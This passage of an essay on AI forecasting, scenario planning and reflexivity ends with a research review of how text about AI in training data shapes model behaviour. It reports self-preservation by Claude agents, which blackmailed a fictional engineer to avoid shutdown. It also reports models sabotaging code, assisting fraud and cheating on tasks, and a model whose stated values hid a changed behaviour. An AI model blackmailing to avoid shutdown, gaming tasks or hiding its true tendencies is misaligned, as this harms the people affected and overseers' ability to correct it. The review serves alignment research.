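Scenario training may have helped here, whereas Tetlock's exercise did harm, because the training included the warning about totals. Nobody tested the effect of the warning separately, so this is a plausible guess. The questions also differed from Tetlock's, staying open for 102 days on average. The volunteers learned to imagine alternatives before giving a probability. They did not build a set of scenarios and test a plan against it, as a government department would.

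### Does scenario planning improve plans?

Research on that practice is much weaker. Frith and Tapinos (2020) argue in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most of the literature describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely supports its recommendations with robust evidence. A technical report by the European Environment Agency reviews 52 studies that evaluated scenarios and still finds a shortage of research on their influence. It warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or have no firm place in the organisation. This makes it harder to judge scenarios by their results.

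Checking whether a set of scenarios included what later happened is easier, but it can make the method look better than it is. Abdelwahed and colleagues used their Polyscene software to generate scenarios for the Suez Canal from the situation on 1 January 2021. The set included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. But its three outcomes were a closed route, diverted ships, or both, which covers every combination of those two disruptions. The set didn't include the production stops of January 2024, and this miss is more informative because it shows an effect that the model didn't produce.

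*The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* argues that the field should run more experiments, using scenario planning as its example. One useful experiment would test the claim about overconfidence. Researchers would randomly choose half of a group of officials to work through scenarios, then ask all of them to answer questions with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer.

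They would need to penalise wide ranges as well as wrong ones, since a range of zero to infinity always contains the answer. A standard rule takes the width of a 90% range and adds 20 times the distance by which it missed. Suppose the officials estimate what METR's 80% time horizon will be on a given date, and it turns out to be 6 hours. A range of 3 to 4 hours scores 1 + 20 × 2, or 41. A range of 2 to 10 hours scores 8, and a range of 0 to 100 hours scores 100. Lower scores are better, so scenarios would pass the test if they moved officials from the first range to the second, but not to the third.

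### Using forecasts to tell scenarios apart

Scenarios are good for raising possibilities but bad for assigning probabilities to them, so it makes sense to have forecasters estimate the probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that combines scenarios and forecasting, meant to help policymakers be less surprised by rare events and better able to decide what to prepare for. In Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's version, planners write scenarios, then draw up several short-range questions for each one. The answers would show whether the world was moving towards that scenario.

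This improves on ordinary signposts because forecasters can estimate the chance of a sign before it appears. If the estimate rises from 10% to 40%, planners get a warning while they still have time to act.

Suppose planners have three scenarios for AI research. In "runaway", AI does most of the research and progress keeps accelerating. In "diminishing returns", AI does most of the research but progress doesn't accelerate for long. In "human-led", people still do most of the research. The following questions might help distinguish them.

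1. If an outside organisation with access to company records publishes an estimate by the end of 2027 of how much AI has speeded up an AI company's research, will the central estimate be at least 4 times?
2. By the end of 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google confirm that it used a model in its own research for at least six months before releasing it?
3. By the end of 2027, will the United States and China sign a written agreement that limits automated AI research?

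Without the opening condition in question 1, forecasters would have to count the lack of an estimate as a "no", even if research was accelerating rapidly and no outsider had measured it.

The table gives invented probabilities of a "yes" in each scenario.

| | Runaway | Diminishing returns | Human-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of the scenario | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| "Yes" to question 1 | 80% | 30% | 5% |
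| "Yes" to question 2 | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| "Yes" to question 3 | 10% | 25% | 20% |

If the answer to question 1 is "yes", we multiply each starting probability by the figure below it to get 0.16, 0.12 and 0.02. These add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 53%, 40% and 7%. A "yes" to question 2 then raises the probability of runaway to 68%. A "no" to question 3 raises it only to 72%, because an agreement is unlikely in all three scenarios. The absence of a treaty is therefore almost no evidence of which scenario is unfolding, even though a treaty might matter more than anything else on the list. The calculation assumes that, within each scenario, the answers don't affect one another.

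Planners can use the same arithmetic to catch the mistake that Tetlock's experts made. The starting probabilities must add up to 100%, and they imply a 30% chance of a "yes" to question 1. If forecasters put that chance at 55%, the planners have misjudged either the scenarios or what each one implies, and they can find out which before 2027 ends.

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI policy. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to agree in advance on observable triggers for revising their assumptions, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help. The right trigger depends on the decision. For example, security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait until AI affects jobs and productivity. They also want conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different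 investment or diplomatic policy. They doubt any of this will happen unless senior officials direct it.

The evidence for combining the methods is indirect. The tournament showed that people can improve at short-range questions, and Tetlock's experiment showed why scenario writers shouldn't assign probabilities unaided. Neither tested whether a cluster of questions identifies the right scenario early or helps officials make better decisions. The tournament also gives some reason for caution. Training in imagining futures produced less accurate forecasts than training in probability, so any advantage of adding scenarios would have to come from better questions.

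Researchers could test that by having one group write questions from scenarios and another from a plain list of expert concerns. The same forecasters would answer both sets. A year later, judges who didn't know which group had written which questions would pick out the developments that had mattered most and count how many each set had covered.

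## Do pictures of AI's future change that future?

Forecasts about AI may change its future because investors, engineers and officials act on what they read, whereas weather forecasts don't change the weather. Reflexivity is the effect that a prediction or story about the future has on that future.

Some predictions help bring about what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip kept doubling. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the American semiconductor industry then made it the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned around it. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Extrapolation worked well for chips partly because a whole industry was working to keep the trend going, so the example makes the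 method look more reliable than it generally is.

Other predictions help to prevent what they describe. Hospitals may fix their software after a warning that criminals will soon use AI to attack them. A single forecast can also have opposing effects. If experts announce that AGI is near, the field may attract more money and talent and move faster, while an alarmed government may try to slow it down.

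### Scoring a warning that worked

Suppose a forecaster publishes an 80% chance that an automated research system will escape its developer's control within three years. Companies respond with better safeguards, the real chance falls to 10%, and no system escapes. Her Brier score is 1.28, where 2 is the worst possible. A colleague who said 10% gets a far better score of 0.02, although he may have been quite wrong about what would have happened without the safeguards.

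Conditional forecasts help a little when a warning might change the outcome. A forecaster could put the chance of a disaster at 80% if companies add no safeguards and 10% if they do. But only one of those conditions can come true, so nobody can score the other forecast. Bad forecasters can also claim that their warning worked when the disaster they predicted doesn't happen. To check that claim, we would need evidence such as near misses, or accidents at companies that ignored the warning.

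A forecaster could instead try to allow for how readers will respond to her forecast. Suppose the real chance of an escape is 80% minus 0.6 times the figure she publishes. If she publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. But if she cares more about preventing escapes than about her score, she should publish 100%, which cuts the chance to 20%, at least until her readers learn to discount her figures. She could avoid the problem by sealing the forecast until the three years were over, but then nobody could use it as a warning.

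The same difficulty affects the test of *AI 2027* suggested earlier. A speed-up still close to 2 in spring 2028 would count against the story only if governments hadn't limited automated research in the meantime.

### Killer robots and public opinion

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation and described the results on Good Authority, a political science website.

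The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

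Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but only the most devoted viewers opposed them more strongly if they had answered the film questions first.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that the label doesn't create public opposition. Carpenter had already found that the label made no difference to support for a ban campaign, although it seemed to affect media coverage.

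It tells us much less about films, because the researchers reminded people of films they had already seen instead of showing them one. If decades of *The Terminator* and its imitators have made Americans in general more fearful, both halves of the sample would be equally fearful, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Devoted viewers also choose what they watch, so something else about them could explain their views.

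The sample size also matters, because with 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about six percentage points. If there were 100 devoted viewers, that threshold would be about 20 points, so other researchers should replicate that result before anyone relies on it. A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch a film about AI or one about something else, and ask for their views several months later.

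### From "WarGames" to a presidential directive

A film can affect policy without moving the public if the right person sees it. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out. On 8 June 1983, according to MEL Magazine, he retold the plot to a White House meeting of cabinet members and congressmen, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* reports that Reagan was told a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought.

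Reagan issued NSDD-145, a directive on computer security, on 17 September 1984, according to the trade blog Smarter MSP. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) describes it as the first White House policy directive on hacking.

Most accounts of this episode rely on one book, *Dark Territory* by the journalist Fred Kaplan, but the book itself gives the film a more limited role. Kaplan (2016) names the directive's main author as Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham was the Pentagon's liaison to the NSA, and Vessey had assigned him to answer Reagan's question. The film gave an insider who already understood the danger an opportunity to write policy about it. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers, including private ones. Congress didn't want a spy agency to have that role and passed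 a law overriding the directive.

The directive also dealt with only part of the film's plot. In the film, the break-in is so dangerous because the military has let a computer control its missiles, and the computer can't tell a game from a war. Reagan's officials addressed the hacking, perhaps because an agency was ready to take on the job.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The interview doesn't show that the story changed any decision. *AI 2027* presents the race with China as a cause of disaster, but a reader could just as easily conclude that America has to win.

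It is also hard to prove that exercises have an effect. Officials have played many of RAND's games, but to show that a game changed policy, a researcher would need a plan from before the game, a revised plan from after it, and some evidence that the game prompted the revision. Players may also disregard a game, as Contact Energy's executives did with their own role-play. Britain's health department did adapt the GO-Science scenarios for its own planning, so there is at least a record of their use. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* in 2025 that he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

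### Does talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that describing AI development as a race is itself risky. Someone who hears that a race is under way may assume that the winner takes the only prize and that rivals are already competing for it. Safety checks then look like lost time and cooperation looks naive. If each side responds by speeding up, they end up in a race even if they weren't in one before.

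The usual reply is that the race exists whatever people call it, because companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, and governments want AI to give them a military advantage over their rivals.

Which side is right depends partly on how dangerous racing is. In one version of the invented two-country payoffs used earlier, a second racer added only a little danger, and each country did best by copying the other. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability q, holding back is worth 3 − 4.5q and racing is worth 2.5 − 3.5q, so racing is better when q is above 50%. Speeches that raise both governments' estimates from 40% to 60% could therefore start a race that neither wanted.

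In the other two cases, talk makes no difference because neither country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. This supports the reply if there is no shared danger. But real governments have to guess which case they are in, and talk of a decisive prize may also affect that guess.

Experiments could measure how the word "race" affects decisions about AI. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were identical, but players cooperated about twice as often in the Community Game. Researchers could give several groups of officials the same facts about American and Chinese AI, call the situation a race in only half the briefings, and compare how much each group spent on safety and how often it offered to negotiate.

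That would still leave open whether a word matters over years of real policymaking. Historians could check what usually happened before governments increased spending or relaxed safety rules. If a rival had made measurable progress, the competition itself was probably driving the decisions. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have a stronger case if the decisions followed alarming speeches made when the rival's abilities had hardly changed.

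### Stories in the training data

Text about AI can also affect AI systems directly. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to act as a helpful assistant. What the model learns about how an AI assistant behaves comes partly from the pretraining text, which includes novels, film summaries and research papers about AI that deceives people or resists being switched off. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that models misbehave because they learned from such text that AI systems do.

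In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch and varying the text about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the documents. For the third, they added machine-written documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and for the fourth, documents about AI systems that behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

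They then gave each version 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Another AI model had written the questions from sources that included *AI 2027*. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and has to choose between its developers' goals and its own. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer before post-training. The added documents covered situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the second.

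| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would produce 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little tendency to misbehave. The added stories about bad AI had a small effect, which disappeared in the other situations. After post-training, the model that had learned from them did better than the ordinary one. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model with good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

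These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version. A model that picks the right answer on a test may still act differently when it controls real tools.

Anthropic has studied larger models in more realistic situations. In an earlier experiment, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI behaves in such stories. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when researchers gave it a different name, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called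 Claude.

The researchers then trained models on new stories about admirable AI systems, none of them about blackmail. These stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good results.

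The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming the original behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. That may be right, but the experiments didn't test the cause. Anthropic tested adding good stories to the training data, but not removing the bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues also point to the company's own safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat and didn't prepare Claude to act as an agent.

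Training on material other than fiction also worked. Conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on a set of three tests from 22% to about 1%. Recent Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's test, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the stories. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't mean a model behaves well elsewhere.

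### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious doubts in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as Tice's, on documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. In one set of documents, the dispatchers follow a charter of rules even when doing so costs money.

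The researchers next gave the largest model 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

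Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In one version, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by only eight percentage points. The two teams rewarded different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's training was designed to reward harmless behaviour, which supported the lesson of the stories, while Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that both followed the charter and made a profit. The effect of good examples may therefore last when later training reinforces it, and fade when that training is ambiguous or contradicts the examples even slightly.

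This matters for automated AI research because a company that rewards its systems for fast results may unintentionally reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would prevent such cheating. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not represent what leading companies do now.

### Filter, add or leave alone?

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* recommends leaving out documents that could teach a model how it works or how developers catch misbehaviour, and predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered data contained few high-stakes dilemmas, while the added documents often described an AI that considered a harmful action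 and rejected it. A model trained without any information about AI risks would also be less useful to safety researchers.

Adding text is easier because developers don't have to find every bad example first. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents during the last 1% of training before post-training. The added documents lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

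But the content of the added text matters. Models that learn to cheat on tasks sometimes start misbehaving in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers stopped this spread with documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour in general. Tice and colleagues found that their more general examples of good behaviour didn't help with a similar problem.

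Writers could also keep some ideas to themselves. *Consider keeping your threat models private* cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models became more likely to cheat after training on text that only described cheating, including statements that Claude often cheats. Later training could reduce the effect. The argument for secrecy is strongest for new and severe threats, but secrecy also keeps the warning from people who could act on it.

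Most stories probably pose only a tiny risk individually. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) about badly behaved AI during pretraining, and the share of misaligned answers rose by at most six percentage points. A 50,000-token story is one hundred-thousandth of that, so a novelist has little reason to make her fictional AI behave better. Publishing detailed instructions for evading a particular monitoring system calls for more care, because a model could use them even if it never imitated a character.
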